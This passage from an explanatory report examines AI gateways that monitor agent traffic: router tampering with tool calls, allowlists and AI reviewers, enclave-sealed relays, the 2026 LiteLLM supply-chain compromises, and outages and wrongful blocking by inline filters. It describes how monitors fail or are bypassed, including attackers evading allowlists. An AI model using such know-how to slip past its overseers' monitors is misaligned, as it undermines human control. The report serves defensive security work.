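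All of this evidence comes from routers that sit in the same position as a monitoring gateway. These routers sell cheap or convenient access, and their operators may profit from stealing. A retailer that runs its own gateway has no such motive, so the 2 per cent rate doesn't apply to it. But a dishonest administrator, or an intruder such as the one behind the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, could still use the retailer's gateway to read and rewrite traffic.

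### What a client can check for itself

The agent's owner can inspect each tool call before the agent carries it out. Fu and colleagues tried an allowlist, which permits only approved web domains and software packages, and it stopped 31 to 44 per cent of the malicious calls, depending on how subtle the tampering was. Separate AI reviewers, each with its own direct connection to a provider, stopped 39 to 64 per cent. Both checks also blocked harmless calls. These made up 30 to 44 per cent of the calls the allowlist blocked and, depending mainly on which model did the reviewing, 9 to 53 per cent of those the AI reviewers blocked.

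Liu's team reported a far better result for a similar allowlist, which according to Crosley blocked every malicious sample and only 1 per cent of harmless commands. The difference probably comes from the samples. Liu's attacks fetched something from an unfamiliar domain or installed an unfamiliar package, whereas many of Fu's wrote faulty code, so an allowlist had nothing to check. In another test by Liu's team, an attacker who knew about the allowlist got past it every time. An allowlist takes few resources to run and stops careless attackers, but it can't make an untrusted gateway safe.

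### What inspection did to encrypted web traffic

Companies were decrypting traffic to inspect it long before they had AI agents. Durumeric and colleagues measured how this affected security in 2015 and 2016. Each browser has a characteristic way of opening an encrypted connection. If a connection is labeled as coming from Firefox but opens in a way that Firefox never does, another program has intercepted it. The team applied this test to nearly eight billion connections at Firefox's update servers, a group of online shops, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's browser would have achieved on its own.

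| Connections observed | Share intercepted | Of those, weaker | Of those, severely broken | Of those, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Online shops | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare (United States) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Online shops, network inspection devices only | – | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |

"Severely broken" means an attacker on the route could have intercepted and decrypted the connection. Devices that companies place on their networks did much worse than interception products in general. With default settings, 11 of the 12 devices tested weakened the connection, and five introduced severe flaws.

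The harm arises because interception moves the job of checking a site's certificate from the browser to the inspection product. The browser sees only the product's own certificate, so it can no longer verify the real site. Three of the 12 devices checked certificates badly, and one of them, from Microsoft, didn't check at all. An attacker posing as a bank could have fooled that device, which would then have given the employee's browser a certificate that the browser trusted. Some manufacturers had shipped encryption software years out of date, and others had made mistakes when writing their own.

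Products and browsers have changed a lot since 2016, so the percentages don't describe today's devices. Durumeric and colleagues counted weak connections, not attacks that exploited them. Interception improved security for some people with old browsers, which explains the 14 per cent in Cloudflare's row. Still, most of the products the team could identify had been installed for protection, whereas the routers in Liu's sample were never meant to protect anyone. The web findings are therefore better evidence than Liu's that an inspection device meant to protect people can damage what it inspects.

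An AI gateway must also check the provider's certificate, since the agent can't check it through the gateway. Durumeric and colleagues urge administrators to test their devices against public sites that deliberately present bad certificates, and a company can do this with a gateway in an afternoon. They also ask makers of antivirus software to reconsider intercepting traffic, because a program on the user's computer can already read the page after the browser decrypts it. Similarly, a retailer that writes its own agent can run a filter inside the agent's program, before the traffic is encrypted, but it must then maintain a filter for each agent.

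### Sealing the gateway in an enclave

Xie and colleagues try to stop the gateway operator from reading or changing the traffic, so that nobody has to detect tampering afterwards. Their system, AEGIS, uses an enclave, a region of a computer's hardware that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the exact program loaded into the enclave and can then issue an attestation, a signed statement of that fingerprint which anyone can trace to the hardware's maker.

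The AEGIS enclave only serves as the endpoint for the client's encrypted connection, relays requests and answers unchanged, and restricts where text may go to a fixed list of provider addresses. Logins, billing, stored provider keys and the choice of account stay on the ordinary host machine. The host selects an approved provider and supplies the key, but it can't specify an address of its own. The enclave sends back token counts, status codes and timings to the host.

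Before sending a prompt, a small program on the client's side checks that the attestation has a genuine signature, that the enclave's debugging functions are off, and that the fingerprint matches a version the client has approved. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number the client has just generated, so an old attestation cannot be reused, and that the attestation matches the certificate of the connection in use. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

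Some existing enclave gateways let clients verify only after they have sent their text, and Xie and colleagues say Phala's service is one of them. In the Phala breach, a client that checked first could have refused to use the under-protected server, provided the attestation covered the missing protection.

An attestation identifies a program but can't show that it is harmless, so someone has to read the code. Xie's team therefore kept the trusted path to 851 lines in five files. The client can rebuild the program from its source and compare fingerprints. It also checks a public log, which stops the operator from showing different versions to different customers. The team planted ten faults in copies of the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The test was small, and a malicious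 author would hide a fault more carefully.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, which is small compared with the roughly one second a model call takes. The same relay running as an ordinary program adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for the other 2.0. Larger requests take longer because the machine has to encrypt every byte and copy it across the enclave boundary. At four megabytes, about the size of a photo, the delay reaches 183 milliseconds.

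In the team's tests, the attacks that Liu and colleagues had described all worked on an ordinary router and all failed against AEGIS. Several dangers remain:

- The host still sees the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Earlier researchers have reconstructed text from this information alone, and a gateway operator is unusually well placed to do so. Xie's team left padding, which would disguise the sizes, for later work.
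- Physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from how the hardware behaves, are outside the design. Researchers have broken enclaves in this way before.
- The provider reads everything, and a dishonest provider or a model that produces a harmful tool call by itself gets past the enclave untouched.
- The host can refuse or cut off requests, so the gateway is as much a single point of failure as before.

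### Where the content monitor can go

AEGIS protects customers from a gateway operator they don't trust, but the retailer installed its gateway to read the traffic. If it adopted AEGIS as designed, its input filter, output filter and log would stop working, because the host would have access only to encrypted text and the relay doesn't edit or record anything. The provider's monitors would keep working, but they enforce the provider's rules, not the retailer's refund policy.

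The simplest answer is to move the filters into the agent's own program, where the text is already readable. This suits a company that controls its agents, but an attacker who takes over an agent can then also switch off its filter. A separate gateway is harder for a compromised agent to disable, which is a good reason to have one.

The monitor could instead run inside the enclave. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier system, Portcullis, that does part of this by replacing sensitive details in a prompt inside an attested gateway and restoring them in the answer. The main drawback is that clients must trust more code. The most similar open enclave gateway, which also selects providers and handles payments, has 10,434 lines of code, against 1,236 for AEGIS by the same count. Filter rules also change often, and each change to the program produces a new fingerprint that clients must approve.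 Clients can agree in advance to accept any version signed with a particular key, but then they must trust whoever holds it.

Letting a relay edit text also weakens its attestation. When a relay passes text on unchanged, its attestation effectively proves that the answer arrived as the provider sent it, but once the enclave may edit text, the attestation proves only that the editing program ran. A monitor that can only pass or refuse messages would keep most of the original guarantee. However, it couldn't mask a card number in an email, so it would have to reject the whole email.

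The monitor's reports can also reveal what messages say. If the operator can write its own rules and see which ones each message triggers, 14 well-chosen yes-or-no rules are enough to work out a four-digit code in a message, because the code has only 10,000 possible values. The rules therefore have to be part of the program that clients approve, and the operator should receive totals rather than a verdict on each message. Human review is harder to include because reviewers need the text itself. The enclave could encrypt flagged conversations so that only reviewers can open them. The host couldn't read them, but this would create a small store of the most sensitive text.

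A monitor based on a language model also needs far more computing power than a relay. Xie's prototype enclave had three gigabytes of memory and a single physical processor core, enough for pattern matching but not for a large model. Such a monitor would need its own attested server, and several companies already run models on attested servers.

Some designs limit what the inspecting machine can read. Durumeric and colleagues mention BlindBox, which searches encrypted traffic for particular strings without decrypting it, and mcTLS, which lets the two ends decide which parts of the traffic each machine between them may access. BlindBox's method could catch a known password in outgoing traffic, but it couldn't judge whether a complaint about a kettle is fraudulent, because that requires understanding the whole message.

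A company worried mainly about altered commands could still let the gateway read traffic if the agent could detect changes. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers, including the name and arguments of each tool call, so that the agent can verify the signature before it acts. A monitor in the gateway could then read and block traffic but not rewrite answers undetected. Liu's team knew of no major provider that offers this. Signing wouldn't stop a gateway from copying passwords, and it would rule out output filters that edit answers in the gateway. A retailer that masks names on the way to the model would have to restore them inside the agent, after checking the signature.

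## Monitoring software as an attacker's way in

An honest company can lose control of its own gateway because other people write and update the program that runs on it. Monitoring software of all kinds attracts attackers. An intruder who takes over one of the retailer's agents gets whatever that agent can reach, but one who takes over a monitor that watches forty agents can usually get the data of all forty.

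A monitor often runs with high privileges, since it can't inspect what it has no permission to read. It connects to many other machines, so an intruder's traffic from it looks normal. Many monitors install their own updates, which gives anyone who controls the update a route into every customer's network. Other defences tend to exempt monitors from checks. A firewall lets a monitoring gateway's traffic through, and administrators may set antivirus software to ignore a monitor's files so the two products don't interfere with each other.

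The best-documented example in AI is LiteLLM, the gateway in the kettle example. It is mainly a routing tool, but it also carries filters, spending limits and logs. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, describes it as converting requests for over 100 models into one standard format. Wiz found LiteLLM in 36 per cent of cloud environments. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

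### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The first attack began with another security tool, Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for known weaknesses. Many developers run it automatically before each release. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the hacking group TeamPCP abused one of Trivy's automated accounts on 19 March to publish a malicious version. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, so developers who had requested an older version by its label got the malicious code too.

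LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a package for users. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so on 24 March it ran the poisoned one. The same environment held the token (a password for programs) that let LiteLLM publish on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. The malicious code copied the token, and the attackers used it to upload two LiteLLM versions of their own.

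This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. Checking the package's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, would not have helped. A matching hash shows only that the user received the file PyPI lists, and PyPI listed the attackers' file.

According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the malware collected login keys for remote servers, credentials for the main cloud services, database passwords, histories of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallets. NHS Digital (2026), which runs technology for England's health service, warned that the malware ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, whether or not the program used LiteLLM, and that part of it survived a restart.

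Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. The times in NHS Digital's alert imply almost three hours. Either was long enough to do damage, because users downloaded LiteLLM over 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). That averages about 130,000 downloads an hour, though not all of them fetch the newest version. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

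TeamPCP stole credentials from one project and used them to get into the next, and one of the victims was an AI gateway. The security company Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. A company that seems too small or dull to interest attackers can therefore still have its keys stolen this way.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. The second attack got around these protections through a mistake elsewhere in the company. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's own investigation.

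On 27 May a LiteLLM employee published a configuration file in a public code repository, exposing the master key to an internal system on which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It was still valid on 8 September, when LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 report, which comes from an outside audit of security controls.

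An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after its publication. The agent system only needed permission to propose code changes, but its operators had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. The token gave the intruder an owner's access to every repository and bypassed GitHub's requests for a second proof of identity before sensitive actions.

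Over the next 11 days, the intruder collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, by running programs inside the company's repositories. In other internal systems, the intruder mainly looked for keys to AI models.

The intruder then tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch them off. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

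Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the two-person rule anyway. They think the intruder used separate accounts because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the audit logs. Requiring approval from a device in the office would still have forced the intruder to change the rule and leave those entries.

A malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23. Docker images of it (packages that include everything a program needs to run) stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that the image labels "latest" and "main-stable" also led to the malicious version, so customers who chose the safer-sounding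 "main-stable" got the malware too.

In March the attackers uploaded their packages with a stolen token, but in October, as LiteLLM admitted, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain key approved a file. This signature was genuine, so a customer who checked it would have been reassured.

As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed this mechanism for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* and found that the malware could also load more code remotely. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* notes that it stole the model providers' keys that LiteLLM stores. The malware also requested the credentials of the machine it was running on from the cloud service, so the attacker could do whatever the company had allowed that machine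 to do.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Wiz recognised this as typical of LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but victims have little reason to come forward. The number of victims may be far below 49,000, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

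### Flaws in the gateway and its filters

Attackers can also exploit a flaw in a gateway that is already running, without needing a poisoned update. In April 2026 LiteLLM published a fix for a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, listed in the public CVE catalogue of known flaws as CVE-2026-42208. The code inserted whatever the caller presented as a key directly into a database query, so a stranger could send database commands instead of a key. Such a flaw is dangerous in a key check, which has to accept input from everyone, including people with no right to enter, and needs access to the database of valid keys.

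Wiz's researchers then examined LiteLLM's code with the help of an AI coding agent. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports another flaw in how the gateway recognised its users. LiteLLM can connect agents to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Some users log in with a token from another service, such as GitHub. LiteLLM can't check these tokens itself and has to pass them on. The code therefore treated every token it didn't recognise as possibly valid elsewhere and opened a session, even if the token was just the letter "a".

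The tools connected to the gateway, and who was allowed to use them, determined what an intruder could do next. If the retailer had made its refund tool available to every user, a stranger could have issued refunds without sending anything to a model, so filters on the model's answers would have had nothing to check. Versions from 1.84.0 onwards fix the flaw, but Wiz saw attackers use it against decoy servers running older versions.

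Shriki also found a serious weakness in the filters. LiteLLM's gateway runs filters that administrators write as short Python programs. Before the fix, an administrator could use this feature to run any command on the machine with the highest level of permission. Only trusted people were supposed to have this access, but 9.6 per cent (about 295) of the 3,074 publicly reachable gateways that Wiz tested accepted a default master key or required no key. On those machines, anyone on the internet could have installed a malicious filter that took over the server.

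This flaw is direct evidence that a monitoring function can give attackers a way in, since a gateway without programmable filters would not have had it. But the 9.6 per cent rate applies only to gateways exposed to the public internet. Many companies keep theirs on an internal network, which an attacker would first need to gain access to.

A less dramatic fault in the same feature became known on 18 March, six days before the first malicious release. If a custom filter returned the whole request it had received, LiteLLM could write the caller's keys into its logs in readable form, even when the filter was working correctly. Administrators and anyone with access to the connected monitoring system could then see the keys, including people who had no need for them.

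Attackers are looking for weak gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers trying single-character tokens on exposed services and using another flaw that let a logged-in user run commands. In November 2026 Amazon reported that attackers' AI agents were searching for exposed gateways. Automated searches make it less safe to rely on a gateway being hard to find, because trying one more address takes almost no effort.

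### SolarWinds, antivirus software and wiretaps

Older monitoring products have failed in the same way on a larger scale. SolarWinds' Orion monitors large computer networks and often holds administrator passwords for the equipment on them. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service added a backdoor to Orion's updates. As with LiteLLM's October release, the company's own systems signed the malicious version. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. SolarWinds had advised customers to exempt Orion's folders from antivirus scanning, so some had turned off a check that might have detected later tampering.

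The 18,000 installations led to roughly 100 deeper break-ins, so download counts are a poor measure of harm. Attackers can be very selective when an update gives them more victims than they have time to exploit.

Antivirus programs are exposed to attack because they open everything that arrives, including files that a cautious user would leave alone. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported serious faults in Symantec's antivirus products. On Windows, Symantec unpacked suspicious files inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker could take over a computer by emailing it a file, even if the recipient never opened the message. Symantec also hadn't updated some of the open-source code it borrowed for at least seven years. An AI filter that unpacks attachments to look for hidden instructions carries some of the same risk, though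 compromising a filter that runs in its own restricted process would give an attacker much less access than compromising one in the kernel.

Telephone networks offer a closer parallel to prompt monitoring, since governments require operators to build in wiretapping functions for the police. Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown intruders used these functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. According to the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, who reconstructed the case in 2007, Vodafone's equipment had the interception functions, but the company had not bought the program that manages them and records their use, so the intruders could listen without creating the usual record.

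In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into the networks of at least nine American telephone and internet companies. The group stole call records and copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. This information can reveal whom the police are watching. An AI provider's list of accounts under investigation would be similarly useful to the people on it.

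In these cases, large, well-funded makers of security products made the same kinds of mistakes as LiteLLM. This weakens the objection that LiteLLM's troubles come only from being a young company in a hurry. The cases don't show how likely an attack on the retailer's gateway is.

### Pinned and delayed updates

Pinning means naming the exact version of a program to install, so that a new release doesn't arrive automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official Docker image were safe in March because that image pinned its components. The pin has to identify the contents of a file. Version labels and image labels such as "latest" aren't enough because they can be changed, as 75 Trivy version labels were.

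A company can also wait before it accepts anything new. PyPI withdrew both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within about three hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. A delay works because somebody else finds the problem first. That can be a security company rather than another customer, since security companies scan new packages as they appear. Endor Labs published its analysis of the October malware the same day. But waiting would hardly have helped against the Orion updates, which customers began receiving in March 2020 and nobody exposed until December.

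Both measures leave old flaws open for longer. A gateway pinned to a version from before April would still have the faulty key check. A sensible rule is to wait a few days before installing ordinary releases, but to install security fixes as soon as someone has reviewed the changes. The review matters because an attacker who knows the rule can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### Keys that expire

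Both LiteLLM attacks used credentials that stayed valid for too long. If the master key published in May had expired after a day, it would have been useless by the end of the month, even though everyone forgot to revoke it. Without expiry, it is hard to guard against people forgetting to revoke credentials.

Short-lived keys offer less protection against a thief who acts immediately. A one-hour key stolen in the first minutes of the October release would probably have expired before the attacker was seen testing Amazon credentials. But malware that stays on a machine can collect the next key. Short-lived keys also need a service that issues them, and if that service stops, every program that depends on it soon loses access.

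In November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key. The pipeline now gets a temporary credential for each signature, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. This change would not have prevented the October release, because the intruder controlled the pipeline and used it to sign the release.

### Least privilege and separate accounts

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code, which was public. If the poisoned scanner had run in an environment without the publishing token, it could have stolen very little. In October, if the token had only allowed proposing changes to a few repositories, someone else would have had to approve the intruder's changes.

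Many monitors need only read access. A program that looks for fraud in a copy of the retailer's traffic doesn't need the ability to change refunds, and without it, an attacker who takes over the program can't change them either. But like any passive monitor, the program can't mask a card number or stop a payment. Read-only access also doesn't protect confidentiality, which the intruders in Athens breached just by listening.

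Using separate accounts for the monitor and the system it watches limits the damage if either is compromised. If the retailer runs its gateway in a cloud account that can't open the order database, malware on the gateway can't use the machine's credentials to copy the customer list. The separation also prevents someone who takes over the refund agent from deleting the logs or switching off the filter. However, the company has more accounts to maintain, and repairs are slower because an engineer tracing a fault may need access to both sides.

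Splitting access between people or accounts helps only if their credentials are also kept separate. LiteLLM's two-person rule failed because one intruder had collected both engineers' tokens through the same repositories. Similarly, if an administrator keeps the passwords for the gateway and the order database in one file, an attacker who obtains that file can get into both.

The retailer can also restrict where the gateway sends data. The gateway needs to reach its model providers, its outside filters and a few internal systems. If a firewall blocks everything else, malware can still read the keys but can't easily send them to an unapproved server. The retailer has to update this rule each time it adds a provider, and an attacker can sometimes get around it by hiding data in traffic to an approved address.

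### Are keys safer in one place?

A gateway lets a company keep its model providers' keys in one place. Suppose each of the retailer's forty agents uses three model providers. Without a gateway, there may be 120 copies of keys spread across the agents' programs, their test versions and developers' laptops. After a theft, somebody would have to find and replace every copy without stopping an agent. With a gateway, the retailer would replace only three keys. Each agent would have only a gateway key with its own spending limit, and an administrator could cancel that key without affecting the other 39 agents.

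Spreading the keys out also doesn't necessarily protect them from the kind of malware that hit LiteLLM. Developers can also build LiteLLM into their programs as a library. If the retailer had done this in all forty agents and let them update automatically, the October release could have infected forty machines, each with its own passwords. A single gateway is easier to pin, update and watch than forty copies of the library.

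However, an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets every key at once, and the attackers searching for gateways know this. Storing the keys centrally makes them easier to revoke, but someone still has to revoke them, as LiteLLM's forgotten master key shows.

For a company with many agents, the argument for a gateway is probably stronger, provided the gateway is better protected than the average program it serves. A gateway open to the internet with its default key falls far short of that. The retailer could also run two gateways, one for agents that issue refunds and another for agents that only draft text. Each would use a different provider account, with a spending cap set at the provider, where an intruder in the gateway can't raise it. The retailer would then have two gateways to update, but a thief who broke into one would not automatically get the keys in the other.

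## Outages and wrongful blocking

An inline monitor can also do harm without an attacker, because every request has to wait for it. Suppose the retailer's refund agent works 99.9 per cent of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the retailer adds a filter that also works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails closed, customers get answers only when both parts work. If the two fail independently, that is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8 per cent of the time, and yearly downtime rises to 17.5 hours.

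Each additional inline component adds almost as much downtime as the first. A request that passes through a gateway, an input filter, a moderation service, the model and an output filter can fail at any of the five. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole chain works 99.5 per cent of the time and is down for about 44 hours a year.

If the filter and the model run in the same data centre and always fail together, downtime stays at 8.8 hours a year, which is less than if they failed separately. Shared failures increase downtime when the second component is a backup. Two gateways that can each carry all the traffic would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year if they failed independently, but one bad update sent to both would stop all traffic.

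If the filter fails open, the agent's downtime stays at 8.8 hours a year, but it works unchecked for about another 8.8 hours. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 false claims a year and the filter catches 900 of them. If the claims arrive evenly, about one more gets through during the unchecked hours. If an attacker can crash the filter and sends all 1,000 claims while it is down, 900 more get through. An availability figure describes breakdowns that happen by chance, so it is almost no guide to those that someone causes.

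### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries the traffic of about a fifth of websites, speeding up pages and inspecting requests for attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Bot Management is an inline monitor, but it protects websites and doesn't oversee AI, so its failure is evidence of the third grade.

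In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published the same day, the company's chief executive wrote that the failure began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on a database (Prince, 2025). To improve security, they wanted each query to run under the account of the user who made it, with that user's own limits. As a side effect, queries for a table's columns also began returning the columns of a second, underlying database. One such query, which did not specify a database, built the "feature file", the list of traits that the bot model uses for scoring. The new file therefore contained duplicates and was more than twice its usual length.

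Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. The software on its servers reserved memory for at most 200 features. The file had previously listed about 60, but the new version exceeded the limit. In the newer of Cloudflare's two proxies (the programs that pass requests on), the code that loaded the file didn't handle this error, so the proxy crashed and visitors got an error page. The bot filter therefore failed closed, apparently without anyone having decided that it should.

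The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who ignored the score noticed nothing. The terms "open" and "closed" don't describe this failure well, because the monitor still returned a score for every request, though a worthless one.

The repair took about three hours, partly because the fault looked like an attack. Engineers had updated only some of the database's machines, so good and bad files alternated, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 the team stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 it had sent an earlier, working file to every server. The last services recovered at 17:06.

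Protective tools also made the outage worse. Customers log in to Cloudflare's control panel through Turnstile, its test for human visitors. Turnstile was down, so anyone who wasn't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, adds that the company's security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair. Software that attaches debugging information to each error also used so much processing power that it slowed responses.

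The Cloudflare outage affected services including OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video generator Sora, and users reported problems with Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A list of user complaints in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also includes Character AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Chapman's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) names Shopify, Dropbox, Coinbase and New Jersey's public transport system among the affected services outside AI. Users couldn't reach the AI models, but nobody reported a fault in the models themselves.

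### Customers who switched the protection off

Some Cloudflare customers restored their websites by routing visitors around Cloudflare. Others wanted to do the same but couldn't, because they couldn't reach the control panel or because Cloudflare also ran their domain name records, which tell browsers where to find a site.

Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS estimated that several well-known sites went without the filter for about eight hours, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime. That is longer than the outage, so some of them were apparently slow to switch back. A filter that works 99.9 per cent of the time would be down for just under nine hours in a whole year.

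Attackers could see which sites had left Cloudflare, since domain name records are public. Turner also suspected that some developers had become careless about common flaws because Cloudflare blocked the usual attacks on them. One company he worked with recorded a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate real attacks from noise. He named no site that intruders had entered, so his account is evidence that sites were exposed, but not yet that any were harmed.

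The retailer would face the same temptation if its gateway stopped on a busy day. An engineer could get the agents working again within minutes by connecting them directly to the model provider and pasting a key into each. The agents would then run without a filter or a log, and forty copies of the key might remain in them long after the gateway had recovered. It is safer to decide in advance who may bypass the gateway, for which agents and for how long, and who checks afterwards that the normal setup has been restored.

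### Two more changes that spread within seconds

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to an urgent attempt to protect its customers from a serious flaw that researchers had just disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company wanted its filter to read up to a megabyte of each request, instead of 128 kilobytes, so that it would catch attempts to exploit the flaw.

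The company introduced that change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. Websites that used the older proxy with Cloudflare's standard filter rules returned errors for nearly every request. In November the newer proxy had crashed and the older one had kept running, so finishing the move to newer code would have prevented only one of the two outages.

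Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, a program that checks incoming requests against policies and usage limits. Google had released new code for it region by region, as good practice recommends. But Google explained in a report quoted by Willison (2025) that the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so the gradual release never tested it. When a policy with blank fields did arrive, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. According to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, the code then tried to use data that didn't exist and crashed.

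The outage affected more than 60 Google products, according to Cyber Security News, including Vertex AI, through which companies use Google's models. Google acknowledged in the report, which the ticketing company Ventrata reposted, that some customers' own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and also failed, leaving them with no signal that anything was wrong.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The most expensive failure of this kind involved Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike that monitors office computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection settings. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

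The new settings referred to 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier settings had accepted anything in the twenty-first place, so the mismatch had caused no problems. This time the program tried to read the missing value and read memory past the end of its list. SecurityWeek lists three causes from the company's investigation: the mismatch between what the checking program had approved and what the sensor received, the faulty read, and the lack of a test that would have caught it. An ordinary program with this fault would have closed, but this one ran in the kernel, so Windows itself crashed, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

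CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but enough to ground flights, postpone surgery and close bank counters. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost 5.4 billion dollars directly. Delta Air Lines alone claimed losses of 500 million dollars. Both figures are rough, and Delta's lawsuit gave it a reason to claim a high one. But the Parametrix estimate leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world, so the full cost was probably higher.

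Withdrawing the file didn't get the computers working again. On many of them, somebody had to start a repair mode by hand and delete the file, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. About 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Cloudflare recovered in hours rather than days because its servers were still running and could receive a good file over the network.

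CrowdStrike has since corrected the fault, and its *Channel File 291 Incident* states that this scenario can no longer recur, though that promise is narrow. Two other changes matter more: CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, and customers can choose to receive them later than others. Microsoft asks its security partners to release updates gradually. In July 2025 it began giving them an early version of a system that lets their products run outside the kernel. It has also built a function that fetches repairs over the internet when Windows can't start. However, malware can more easily switch off a security program that runs outside the kernel.

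An AI monitor could crash computers in the same way if it watched a coding agent's commands from inside the operating system.

### Wrongful blocking

A customer whose legitimate request is refused is no better off than during an outage, and wrongful blocks can easily stop more legitimate requests than downtime does. A filter that fails closed and is down 0.1 per cent of the time loses one request in 1,000. One that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of requests loses ten, while the status page shows it working normally. Wrongful blocks disrupt agents more than chatbots because agents need many approvals in a row. If a task has 30 checked steps, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrongful block, 26 per cent of tasks will hit at least one. The blocks are also spread unevenly. A shop that sells gas detectors may have its product names refused all day, while other shops never notice a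 problem.

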